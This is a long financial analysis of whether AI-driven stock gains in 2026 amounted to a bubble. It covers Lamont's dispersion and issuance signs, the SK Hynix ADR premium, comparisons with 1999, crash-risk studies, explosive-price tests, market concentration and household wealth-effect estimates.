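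Profits at S&P 500 companies grew by 28% in the year to that quarter. Lamont cites a calculation by Baolian Wang that growth would have been about 16% without $69 billion of such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. Investors who take the 28% at face value may pay more for shares, and higher prices then produce more gains to report. Falling prices have the opposite effect. Analysts usually try to leave one-off gains out of their own profit figures, so the gains probably distorted reported profits more than forecasts. Even growth of 16% was more than twice the long-run average.

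### Dispersion in April and May

The post that made headlines came out in the week after the 5 June sell-off. It was about return dispersion, or how widely the returns of different shares spread around the market's return. Acadian Asset Management's *The whirlwind is upon us* defines it as the standard deviation of monthly returns across shares, weighted by company value:

dispersion = √( Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − R)² )

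Here wᵢ is a company's weight in the index at the end of the previous month, Rᵢ is its return during the month, and R is the return of the whole index. Suppose that 90% of an index returns 2% and the other 10% returns 32%. The index returns 5%, and dispersion is √(0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27²) = 9%. If every stock had returned 5%, the index would still have returned 5%, but dispersion would have been zero.

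Lamont applied the formula to the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers large and medium-sized companies around the world, for each of the 377 months from January 1995 to May 2026. The five highest readings were:

| Month | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | 18.2% |
| February 2000 | 15.9% |
| May 2026 | 15.6% |
| April 2026 | 15.0% |
| April 2009 | 14.8% |
| Average since 1995 | 7.6% |

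A few giant companies had dominated the index for years without producing anything like this. In May, much of the movement came from Micron and SK Hynix, which began the month at only 0.6% and 0.5% of the index.

Micron: 0.6% × 87.8% ≈ 0.5 percentage points

SK Hynix: 0.5% × 78.6% ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The index returned 5.2%, so companies that made up 1.1% of its value produced 17% of its return. Nvidia, with a weight of 4.9%, added 0.3 percentage points because its shares rose only 5.8%. In more than 800,000 monthly returns since 1995, no other company with a weight of 1% or less had moved the index as much in a month as Micron did.

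With these rounded weights, the two memory makers account for a little over a quarter of the sum under the square root. Without them, dispersion would have been about 13%, still far above average, so other technology companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan must also have pulled well away from the rest of the market.

The two high dispersion readings from the dot-com boom came close to its peak, but the one in April 2009 came the month after the low of the financial crisis, which Lamont considers the best time to buy shares since 1990. An investor who sold whenever dispersion was this high would have escaped the dot-com crash but missed most of the recovery from the financial crisis.

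Lamont also worried about fund managers whose results are compared with the index. A manager who owned neither Micron nor SK Hynix fell 0.9 points behind the index in May. To avoid falling further behind, such managers might buy chip shares they think are overpriced, which would push prices up again. Such buying would have added to the crowding that many strategists blamed for the June sell-offs.

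### What the June post left open

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, presented Lamont's post as a change of mind. It was easy to read that way because Lamont had written that "the season of chaos is at hand". Lichtenberg also mentioned warnings from Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio, but noted that Lamont had not given a verdict.

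In the post Lamont calls dispersion "only a minor bubble symptom", and it is not one of his four signs. He expected large gaps between winners and losers to continue but did not predict that AI shares would fall. Acadian Asset Management gives two precedents with opposite outcomes. The technology shares that soared in December 1999 later lost their gains. News of a Covid vaccine lifted Disney and hurt Netflix on 9 November 2020, and both shares kept moving in the same directions over the following months. Lamont expected prices to reverse if speculation had caused the dispersion of 2026, and to keep going if real news about profits had caused it.

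The 23 June sell-off fits well with the prediction of large gaps, since memory makers plunged while Microsoft rose. It is much weaker evidence of a reversal, because Micron kept most of its gains for the year.

### SK Hynix at two prices

On 10 July SK Hynix began selling American depositary receipts (ADRs), which trade in the United States and represent shares in a foreign company. The sale raised about $27 billion. Lamont wrote in *Hynix Hijinks* that by 14 July the ADRs cost 49% more than the Korean shares they represented.

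Traders would normally close such a gap by buying the Korean shares, converting them into ADRs and selling those, but conversion required approval from regulators. Investors could still buy the Korean shares, sell borrowed ADRs and wait for the two prices to meet. Lamont points out that in March 2000 the ADRs of Infosys, an Indian software company, reached a premium of 136%. Someone who had bought $100 of SK Hynix shares in Seoul and sold $149 of ADRs would lose $87 if the premium rose that far and the Korean price stayed the same, and might run out of money before the gap closed.

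Some US funds may hold only shares listed in the United States, and some small investors probably didn't know the Korean shares existed. Neither reason explains why individual investors in South Korea bought $500 million of the ADRs by 17 July, when they could have bought shares in the same company at home for a third less.

The premium comes close to the clean test of market prices that Thaler had discussed with Fama. Thaler and Lamont wrote a paper together on such cases. Nobody knew the true value of SK Hynix, but ownership of the same company should not have cost 49% more in New York than in Seoul, so at least one price was wrong. Lamont said he couldn't tell which. The gap is good evidence that people were trading AI shares carelessly, but it doesn't show that the Korean price, or the price of Micron, was too high. James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, went further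 and took the premium as a sign that the AI trade had overheated, according to Financial News' *U.S. WSJ Warns of Premium on SK hynix ADRs* (2026).

SK Hynix's listing was also relevant to Lamont's favourite sign of a bubble, because foreign companies tend to rush to sell shares in the United States when prices there are too high. He saw no rush yet. To him, SK Hynix's sale looked like SpaceX's, a huge sale that few other companies had followed.

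The gaps between shares' returns widened again at the end of July. Microsoft gained $450 billion of market value on 30 July, and Apple lost $360 billion the next day. Daily dispersion that week was the third highest since 2015, according to *Top economist says it's 'panic season' in markets* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The headline refers to Lamont's older argument that crashes tend to come between August and October, when many traders are on holiday. He had put the chance of a disaster in those months at only about 10%.

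### From "not yet" to 70%

In November Lamont decided that the missing sign had appeared. US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the 12 months to 12 November, equal to 3.1% of the market's value, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. He told Fortune that all four signs were now basically present and that there was a 70% chance of an AI bubble in US shares.

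Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that SpaceX accounted for $2.2 trillion of that total. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. The Magnificent Seven had issued a net $276 billion, so the remaining companies were still buying back about $84 billion more than they sold. Lamont agreed that one company does not make a wave of new shares, but added that such waves might also be concentrated when a handful of companies dominate the market.

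The new figures also don't quite match the old ones. In January Lamont put net buybacks at 0.9% of the market, or around $500 billion a year. In November he gave only $69 billion, or about 0.1%, for the 12 months to November 2025. The later series uses some different data and seems to give higher readings, so it is safer to compare its figures only with each other. In that series, excluding SpaceX, companies went from $69 billion of net buybacks to $192 billion of net issuance in a year. The amount was small for a market worth more than $75 trillion.

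Other measures show more clearly that the supply of shares was growing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026) put net issuance at $612.8 billion in the second quarter. That figure evidently does not count SpaceX at its full value. International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026) reported a warning from the fund manager GMO that further sales could contribute to a 20% drop in US shares.

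Lamont was unsure whether companies were selling shares because they thought the shares were overpriced or just because they needed money for data centres. He told Lichtenberg it "could be both". The two motives are hard to separate. A company that needs cash can usually borrow instead, and would probably do so if it thought its shares were cheap. But the hyperscalers had already borrowed a great deal, and lenders had begun to ask for slightly higher yields, so selling shares may have been prudent even at a fair price.

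He also thought the case for overvaluation had strengthened, because long-term interest rates after inflation had risen by about a percentage point during the year. But he still called the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued". He wanted to see, among other things, a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller IPOs, around five a week, before he would be certain of a bubble. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, the day after the interview appeared, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026).

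## The Wall Street argument over a repeat of 1999

Lamont was one of many people comparing 2026 with the last years of the dot-com boom. Around the time of the June sell-offs, the investor Ray Dalio, the banker Jamie Dimon and strategists at several large banks all cited earlier booms, but they disagreed about what was likely to happen next. By some measures, share prices were nearly as high as in 1999. But the leading companies were far more profitable than most dot-com companies had been, and the largest could still afford their debts.

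### The two booms measure by measure

| Measure | 1999 and early 2000 | June 2026 | Does it support the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 | About 25 at the peak | 20 to 21 | Partly |
| Shiller's ten-year ratio | 44.19 at the peak | 42.84 at the early June high | Yes |
| Profitability of the leading companies | Many internet companies made losses, but Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were very profitable | Nvidia, the memory makers and most hyperscalers were very profitable | Mostly not |
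| Debt of the leading companies | Telecom companies had borrowed heavily | Hyperscalers' debts were small relative to earnings but growing fast | Not yet |
| Five-year return on chip shares | More than 900% in March 2000 | 470% early in the year, and much more by June | Yes |

US shares would have had to rise by about another fifth, with no change in profit forecasts, to be as expensive by the forward ratio as they were in March 2000. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman Sachs' charts showed the main US indexes in the top quarter of their ranges for the past 20 and 30 years. If profits fell 16% short of the forecasts, investors who thought they were paying 21 times profit would have paid 25. Analysts were also too optimistic in 2000, so such a shortfall would weaken the contrast with that year only if the 2026 forecasts were even further off, as Lamont feared.

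The Shiller ratio is the strongest evidence for the comparison. Its early June high was within 4% of the record set in December 1999, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle (2026). Fortune (2026) counted only 21 earlier months with a ratio above 40, all between January 1999 and September 2000. That count uses monthly figures, so it leaves out a few days above 40 in January 2022, just before US shares lost a quarter of their value in nine months. After September 2000, the S&P 500 did not return to its old level for good until February 2013. This is a frightening precedent, but the 21 months all come from one boom, so they can't show how often prices this high lead to a crash.

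People who reject the comparison with 1999 usually point to profits. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that AI companies, unlike the dot-coms, "actually have earnings", Fortune reported. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence up to May, lists Nvidia's revenue as $81.6 billion in a single quarter of early 2026. Analysts expected the chip companies in the S&P 500 to earn about 95% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to Inside Retail.

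But analysts had already forecast much of that growth in January, when they expected an increase of 62%. Their forecast for 2026 profits had therefore risen by only about 20% since then (1.95 ÷ 1.62 = 1.20), while the chip index was up 73% for the year even after the fall of 5 June. Later in the summer, Natixis gave a much higher figure, with forecasts for chip and memory companies up more than 70% since January. The two figures may cover different companies, but they probably also cover different years. If so, much of the rise in prices was based on profits expected after 2026, which are the most at risk if the memory shortage ends. Cisco was also very profitable in March 2000, and its shares still lost most of their value after its customers cut back.

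The comparison with the late 1990s is weaker on debt. Telecom companies then borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and several went bankrupt when demand grew more slowly than they had planned. The hyperscalers were in a safer position in 2026, but their borrowing was growing. Wang and Chen consider heavy borrowing one of the conditions that would make an AI bubble more dangerous.

The Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* offered reassurance early in 2026 that the chip companies in the S&P 500 had returned 470% over five years, about half as much as in the five years to March 2000. The chip index then gained 93% in the first half of the year. The same gain after the article appeared would have raised the S&P group's 470% to about 1,000%. The true figure was probably lower, because the S&P group gives more weight to Nvidia, which rose much less than its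 rivals, and because some of the 93% came before the article. Even so, much of the gap with the five years to March 2000 had probably closed by June.

Shares with very large gains were still less common than in 2000. Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm, looked for S&P 500 companies whose shares had doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It found 29 on 30 October 2025, compared with 46 at the high point in 2000, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition*. Eighteen of the 29 were connected with AI. The count predates the rally of April to June, which must have added to it.

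### What investors and banks expected

Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg Television on 3 June that his bubble indicators were rising "close to—not at—the same level" as in 1929 and 2000. The indicators track sentiment, valuations and market concentration. They are private, so outsiders can't check how they are built or how often they have given false alarms.

Dalio's account of how bubbles end is more useful. He thinks they burst when investors have to sell assets to raise money, for example to pay debts or taxes. Wealth on paper can grow without limit as long as few people try to spend it. If he is right, bad news about AI matters less than anything that forces people to raise cash, such as margin loans in Seoul or a series of enormous share offerings in New York. There was some forced selling in June, but it was small.

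Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told a conference on 27 May that there was "a lot of exuberance out there". Companies were rapidly buying each other and selling shares, and hardly anyone was hesitating. The mood reminded him of 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007, when business was strong and most people thought the good news justified high prices. Shares fell heavily within about two years of each.

The list is less persuasive than it sounds, because Dimon chose the years knowing what came next. A fair test would also include confident years that weren't followed by serious trouble. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave his speech about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and share prices rose for more than three years afterwards. Dimon's second argument doesn't depend on the choice of years. He estimated that the US government had run deficits of $10 trillion to $12 trillion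 over six or seven years, and said that much of this money ended up as company profits. If so, a normal-looking price-earnings ratio could be misleading, because profits would shrink if the government borrowed less.

On 1 June, Deutsche Bank's economists described 2026 as "1999 meets 1990, but hopefully not 1973". They meant that enthusiasm for technology had combined with an oil shock like the one that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and they hoped to avoid anything as bad as the 1973 oil crisis. The bank kept its year-end target of 8,000 for the S&P 500, 8% above the close on 5 June. That target is consistent with the comparison, since 1999 was an excellent year to own shares. People who took "1999" as a warning were thinking of the crash that began in 2000.

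Goldman Sachs' strategists were slightly more optimistic, with a target of 8,300 in 12 months' time, 12% above the 5 June close. Deutsche Bank's target assumed a price-earnings ratio of about 25 and Goldman's a forward ratio of about 21, so Goldman seems at first to have expected cheaper shares at a higher price. The difference lies in the profits:

Deutsche Bank: 8,000 ÷ 25 = $320 of profit per share

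Goldman Sachs: 8,300 ÷ 21 = $395 of profit per share

Analysts were forecasting S&P 500 profits of about $324 a share for 2026 and $378 for 2027. Deutsche Bank was evidently using profits for 2026, and Goldman's figure must extend into 2028. Both targets depended on investors continuing to pay high prices for those profits. If Deutsche Bank was right about profits but the price-to-earnings ratio fell to 20, the index would end the year at 6,400, 13% below its 5 June close. On 2 December the index was at 7,401, so it needed to gain 8% in four weeks to reach the bank's target.

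Goldman also raised its forecast for the proceeds of US IPOs in 2026 from $160 billion to $225 billion. It expected share sales of all kinds to raise $675 billion, about 1% of the value of the US market. By Lamont's measure, net issuance was 5% of the market in March 2000. The two figures are calculated differently, but they suggest that the supply of new shares in 2026 was still far below its level in 2000.

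Between the two sell-offs, Merrill, Bank of America's wealth management business, called the AI rally "not necessarily a bubble". Its *Capital Market Outlook* (2026) of 15 June described the rally as a structural shift that would take several years. Merrill saw falls during the year as a routine part of long-term gains and told clients to stay diversified, because nobody could be sure of the timing. This is sensible advice for most savers, but it would have been equally sensible in 1999, when technology shares were overpriced even though the internet really was a structural shift. Another part of the bank was much gloomier. Fortune reported on 5 July that BofA expected a "snapback" in which the market would lose much of the year's gains.

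Others thought the boom was near its end but had one more steep rise to come. On 26 June Fortune reported a forecast that AI shares would go through a "blow-off phase" before the bubble popped. Capital Economics, a research firm, had said in February that the bubble would burst in 2027, according to Fortune. Its evidence was that small companies, cheap shares and defensive businesses had each outperformed their opposites by about 10 percentage points since the start of the year. Small companies had also begun to do better before the crash of 2000, Fortune (2026) reported. The firm acknowledged that the shift was still tiny compared with the long rise before it. If the February shift was a warning, it came early, because chip shares then rose by nearly 70% in about two months, according to Vested Finance's *AI Bubble or Structural Shift?* (2026).

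GMO (2026), a fund manager that has long warned about bubbles, was more specific about how to recognise the top. It was already calling AI a bubble in January, but was waiting for the most speculative shares to collapse, for high-quality shares to far outperform the rest and, usually, for the whole market to rise more slowly. These signs were hard to find in June. The S&P 500 set a record at the start of the month, and the chip index set one the day before the second sell-off. Micron kept most of its gains for the year even after that sell-off.

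### How often large run-ups end in a crash

The best evidence on whether anyone can spot a bubble in advance is still the study by Greenwood and colleagues. Of the 40 US industries in the study whose stocks had doubled in two years and far outpaced the market, 21 later crashed, losing 40% or more. To exclude mere recoveries from a slump, the study counted only industries that had also returned at least 50% over five years. The table adds results for other thresholds and for shares outside the United States.

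| Minimum two-year return, both in total and above the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (any two-year period) | | 14% | | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The crash risk for 2026 depends on which shares are measured. Barron's reported that the two-year return of the whole US technology sector had peaked in early January at 69 percentage points above the S&P 500's, which suggests a crash risk of between 20% and 36%. Chip shares had risen more than 230% in the 14 months to late June, which puts them in the bottom row even after subtracting the market's gain. But that row is based on only 15 US cases, and the figures for other countries rise less steeply.

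Four of the 21 US crashes came from the dot-com boom, and they show that a correct warning can come more than a year early. Computer hardware and software both met the test in March 1999. Hardware shares then gained another 113% over 17 months, and software shares gained 59% over 11 months. By March 2001, however, hardware shares were 32% below their March 1999 level and software shares were 36% below theirs. Electronic equipment, the category that includes chipmakers, met the test only in December 1999, three months before its peak.

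Chip shares in the S&P 500 had already passed the test when Barron's published its article, so the two-year period began well before June. In the first half of 2026, the chip index rose far more than the 30% that industries gained on average between passing the test and peaking. That could mean the boom was nearing its end, but chip shares could also turn out like the 19 cases that didn't crash.

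Strong business results offer limited reassurance, because growth in an industry's sales did not help predict which US run-ups would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. Crashes were more likely after volatility, share sales and steep late gains. They were also more likely when the whole market was expensive relative to profits, as it was by June 2026, and when an industry's newest companies had gained the most. Chip shares did not fit that last pattern, because Micron, Intel and AMD are all decades old.

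*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extends the industry study to 2024 and repeats it with data from 1871 to 1938. It concludes that booms do not reliably predict crashes but do predict volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely. On that view, chip shares in June were more likely than usual to rise or fall sharply. Greenwood and colleagues had found that volatility explained only a small part of their own results.

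Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bubble. Goetzmann and colleagues require a crash that wipes out the earlier gains, and they find such cases extremely rare. A 40% fall would not necessarily do that. If the chip index rose by 230% and then fell by 40%, people who bought when the rise began in the spring of 2025 would still have almost twice their money (3.3 × 0.6 = 1.98), even though people who bought in June 2026 would have suffered a crash.

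Some investors also find widespread talk of a bubble reassuring, because they think real bubbles catch people by surprise. A 2025 study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood gives this some support. It examined highly valued US shares that soared and then crashed, and found that the press rarely used the word "bubble" even during the crash, according to The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025). By that standard, the talk of a bubble in 2026 was unusual. But the study also found that the risk of a crash was highest where profit forecasts were most optimistic, and forecasts in 2026 were extremely optimistic.

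### Tests for explosive prices

Other researchers ignore profits and look only at the pattern of prices. They reason that a bubble can last only if investors expect it to keep growing. Suppose a share is really worth $100 but sells for $150, and investors want a return of 8% a year. The extra $50 will never pay a dividend, so investors will keep the share only if they expect that $50 to grow to $54 after a year and $58.32 after two. The real value normally grows more slowly, because part of the return on it comes as dividends. The bubble therefore makes up more and more of the price, and the price rises faster and faster.

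Statisticians look for this acceleration by fitting an equation to the price, usually in logarithms:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's (or last month's), μ is a constant and uₜ is random noise. If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If δ is greater than 1, each rise tends to produce a bigger one, and the price is called explosive. The most widely used version, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, runs the test over many periods and checks whether the strongest result is larger than chance would produce.

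Researchers who applied such tests to the AI boom reached different answers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, reported in *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) that the S&P 500 and gold had both entered explosive territory, which had not happened in at least 50 years. Gold earns no profits from AI, so this result may have more to do with small investors, who were buying both heavily, than with technology. The BIS also warned that the test does not show when a bubble will burst.

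Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran the standard test on the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq from 1975 to December 2025. It found explosive prices from November 1999 to March 2000 but none during the AI boom. The paper mentions an earlier study, co-written by Phillips and Shi, that did find them during the AI boom. The same method can evidently give different results depending on the period and how the researcher prepares the data.

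Chen and colleagues argue that the test also tends to give false alarms when a new technology spreads. Profits then grow faster for a time, and investors who correctly foresee this push prices up in a way that looks explosive. In simulations of a technology boom without a bubble, the standard test wrongly found a bubble at least 93% of the time.

To address this, they estimated what the Nasdaq should have been worth and tested only the difference between that estimate and the actual index. They measured how the index had moved with patents, productivity and spending on information technology from 2006 to 2019, then used that relationship to predict prices from 2020 to 2025. The actual Nasdaq was about 17% below the prediction on average, and the difference was not explosive. The same method still found a bubble in the four months before the March 2000 peak, though not under some other reasonable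 assumptions.

This is evidence against a bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole, but technology spending is a flawed measure of true value. When AI shares are expensive, companies can easily raise money to spend on data centres. That spending then raises the estimate of what the shares ought to be worth, which could have made a bubble harder to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their result does not rule out speculation. The standard test also only just detected the dot-com bubble, so its failure to find one in 2025 is not very reassuring.

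*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) corrected for a different problem, which is that share prices swing more widely at some times than at others. An older test that ignores this found bubbles in 10 of 11 large technology and chip companies between 2018 and 2020, which is hard to believe. The paper's own test found a bubble only in Tesla. For 2022 to 2026, it found no bubble in the Nasdaq but signs of bubbles in six of 12 companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet, TSMC and Micron. It dated the start of those in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron to September or October 2025 and found no end date. Such a test should find a bubble by chance in about one company in ten. Six of 12 is well above that, but these shares tend to rise and fall together, so the results are not independent.

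Micron gave the strongest signal. It also illustrates Chen and colleagues' objection, because its quarterly revenue had more than quadrupled in a year and a steep rise in its share price was to be expected. The test dates the end of Nvidia's supposed bubble to September 2024, but no lasting collapse followed. The shares kept rising that autumn, and the company was worth about $4.5 trillion by March 2026. For the 1990s, the same test dates the start of the Nasdaq's bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak, which would have been too early to be of much use to an investor.

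Sarkar and Wells' results fit a bubble in some AI shares better than one in the whole market. Wang and Chen also think any bubble was limited to parts of the industry, but they worry most about privately owned AI labs, software companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. They think the big listed suppliers had solid businesses. An investor who trusted the price tests would have sold Micron, but Wang and Chen's view gave more reason to worry about OpenAI's upcoming IPO.

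None of these tests could settle the argument in June, because much of the steepest part of the rally came too late for them to cover. The BIS and Chen and colleagues used data that ended in 2025, and Sarkar and Wells finished their paper in May.

### Why the June falls fitted both arguments

1999 had many sharp one-day falls, as Lichtenberg pointed out after the first sell-off, and the dot-com boom continued after each one. Investors who thought 2026 was another 1999 could therefore see 5 June as a typical bad day in a bubble that had further to rise, while those who saw a lasting shift in the economy could treat it, as Merrill did, as a routine fall in volatile shares.

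An example with invented numbers shows how little such a fall can change. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance of a bubble. Shares that have risen this fast swing widely in any case, so the investor puts the chance of two falls like June's in one month at 30% in a bubble and 25% in a healthy boom. After seeing both falls, the investor should raise the chance of a bubble to:

0.5 × 0.30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 55%

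The falls would be strong evidence only if they were much more likely in one case than in the other. Goetzmann and colleagues found that booms are followed by volatility in both directions, which suggests that the falls were not much more likely in either case.

A longer and deeper fall would have weakened the case for a structural shift. In 17 of the 21 US crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, the industry's stocks lost at least 20% in a single month. After the sell-off on June 23, the chip index was still up about 5% for the month. Lower profit forecasts would also have weakened the case, but analysts were raising theirs, and Micron's results the day after the sell-off were far better than expected.

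The forecast of a last surge was the hardest to test. If chip shares had soared in June, its supporters could have said that the surge had begun. The shares fell instead, but the surge could still come later. Capital Economics's forecast was easier to test because it gave a year. It will have been wrong if AI shares are still rising at the end of 2027.

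## Concentration in a few companies and what a crash could cost

Economists disagreed in June about how likely a crash was, but some people warned that one would do more damage than any previous crash. A few very large companies made up an unusually large share of the stock market. Americans also had more wealth relative to the size of the economy than before earlier crashes, and foreigners owned far more US stocks than in 2000.

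### Ten companies and the S&P 500

David Kelly's figures, which Lichtenberg reports, gave the ten largest companies just over 41% of the S&P 500's value and 33% of its profits, leaving about 59% and 67% for the rest. Dividing each group's share of the value by its share of the profits gives its price-earnings ratio relative to the whole index:

Ten largest: 41 ÷ 33 = 1.24

All the others: 59 ÷ 67 = 0.88

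The ten companies' ratio of price to forecast profit was 41% higher than that of the others. If the whole index traded at 21 times forecast profit, the ten traded at about 26 times and the others at about 18.5.

If the ten companies lost 30% of their value and no other share moved, the index would fall by 0.30 × 41%, or about 12%, which is enough to count as a correction. A 30% fall is not an extreme assumption, because if profits stayed the same, a 29% fall would only bring the ten companies down to the price-earnings ratio of the rest of the index.

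A fall in the ten companies' shares alone could not match the dot-com crash, though. Those shares would have to lose 61% of their value to take 25% off the index. Even if they became worthless, the index would fall 41%, less than it did between 2000 and 2002. The largest estimates of crash losses assume that most other shares would fall too.

*Semiquincententacles*, a JPMorgan review of US markets (Cembalest, 2026), counts 42 S&P 500 companies with ties to AI. They had produced 65% to 80% of the index's returns, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of these companies are each other's customers, so a cut in the hyperscalers' budgets would also hurt Nvidia and the memory makers.

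The ten largest companies had made up just 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015. But when Cembalest compared national share indexes, only Japan's and India's were less concentrated than the American one. In South Korea, two chipmakers made up more than half of the KOSPI. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a crash in most of the other markets would cost the rest of the world much less than an American crash would.

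Concentration is also a poor guide to when to sell. It rose for a decade in which US shares did very well, even though they fell by about a quarter in 2022. Anyone who sold because of concentration missed most of the gains.

The largest companies' profits are real, and good businesses are worth higher prices. Cembalest puts the return on assets of US technology companies at 15%, compared with 8.5% in Europe. In the simplified price formula, with a discount rate of 8% and half of profits paid out, a price-to-earnings ratio of 26 instead of 18.5 requires profits to grow about 0.8 percentage points a year faster forever, which is a demanding assumption but not an absurd one. The greater worry is that some of these profits depend on one another.

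### Who warned of record losses in June

*Should we fear an AI bubble bust?*, by Iseni of the news agency AFP, reported that some experts thought the fallout could be bigger than anything Wall Street had seen. The main expert in the article, Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thought that shares were probably overpriced and that a fall in the biggest companies would "be felt across the board". The five largest companies were worth $18 trillion, almost as much as China's yearly output. Goldstein did not estimate the losses. Brent Fredberg of Brandes Investment Partners was less worried and saw less wild speculation than in the late 1990s.

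Iseni argues that the dot-com crash mostly wiped out smaller companies, while a crash in 2026 would hit some of the world's largest. This exaggerates the difference, since Cisco was one of the world's most valuable companies when its shares collapsed.

Carson Block, an investor known for betting against companies, warned in a June essay for The Economist that AI could cause a financial crisis comparable to the one in 2008. According to The Spectator Australia, the BIS compared the investment boom with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. It thought a real breakthrough had in each case attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify. This pattern is closer to what Lamont calls overbuilding than to a stock market bubble.

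Household assets of all kinds were close to 630% of US GDP by Kelly's figures, higher than before the dot-com crash or the crash of 1987. The same percentage fall in prices would therefore cost households more relative to GDP. This is a better reason to worry than a record loss in dollars, which is not very informative because the economy and the stock market are much larger than they were in 2000.

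### How much households could lose

The best-known estimate comes from an essay that Gita Gopinath wrote for The Economist eight months before the June sell-offs (reprinted in Ara, 2025). She had recently left the International Monetary Fund, where she was the second most senior official. She calculated that a crash as large as the dot-com one would cost US households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's GDP. It would cut consumer spending growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by two, not counting any fall in investment. According to The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), that would stop US growth.

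The economist Menzie Chinn made a similar calculation in Econbrowser's *What If?*, but assumed a fall of 26%, the size of the drop between late 2000 and late 2001. Households owned about $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds, so they would lose $13.3 trillion. Gopinath's $20 trillion is 39% of the same holdings, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the size of the assumed fall. Neither estimate includes the probability of such a fall.

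In September 2026, the German insurer Allianz published a larger estimate, that a 25% fall in the S&P 500 could cost US households up to $27 trillion, or 14% of their net worth, and push the economy into recession. *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026) and *AI財富熱潮恐讓美國家庭面臨27兆美元蒸發風險* (方, 2026) both reported the estimate, the second in more detail.

That figure is hard to explain with the fall in US shares alone. A 25% fall in the whole US stock market, worth about $75 trillion by November, would wipe out roughly $19 trillion, and foreign investors would bear some of that loss. Allianz must have included losses on other assets, such as foreign shares or homes, or assumed that many household investments would fall further than the index.

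### How falling shares reduce spending

People who feel poorer tend to spend less, even if they have not sold any shares. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually measure it in cents of yearly spending for each dollar of wealth gained or lost.

The effect of stock wealth on spending is hard to measure because good economic news raises both share prices and spending. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, addressed this problem by comparing different parts of the United States. When the national market rises, places where people own more shares gain more wealth. If this wealth leads people to spend more, local businesses such as restaurants should hire more people there, while factories that sell to the whole country should not. The researchers found this pattern and estimated that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each additional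 dollar of stock wealth.

Other estimates are much lower. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, uses 0.8 cents. In another article, RSM cites a Federal Reserve study that found the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The richest fifth owned about $53 trillion of shares and funds in mid-2026, and everyone else owned about $8 trillion. Applying each group's rate to its holdings gives an average of 1.7 cents, about twice RSM's figure. The study's rates cover all kinds of wealth, so they may not be right for shares.

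The table shows what these rates imply if the $61 trillion of holdings loses 25%, or about $15 trillion. It also includes a rate of 5 cents, the higher of the two that Chinn tried. US consumers spend roughly $21 trillion a year.

| Spending lost per dollar of wealth lost | Source of the rate | Yearly fall in spending | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cents | RSM | $122 billion | 0.6% |
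| 1.7 cents | Federal Reserve study, weighted by holdings | $256 billion | 1.2% |
| 3.2 cents | Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | $488 billion | 2.3% |
| 5 cents | Chinn's higher rate | $763 billion | 3.6% |

US consumer spending grew by 2.1% in 2025. If the 3.2-cent estimate is right, a 25% fall in shares would wipe out about a year's growth. Under RSM's estimate, the effect would be hard to notice. Economists have not settled how much people cut their spending when their shares lose value, so such a fall could do little harm or start a recession. Chinn expected the cut in spending to be spread over several years, which would reduce its effect in any one year.

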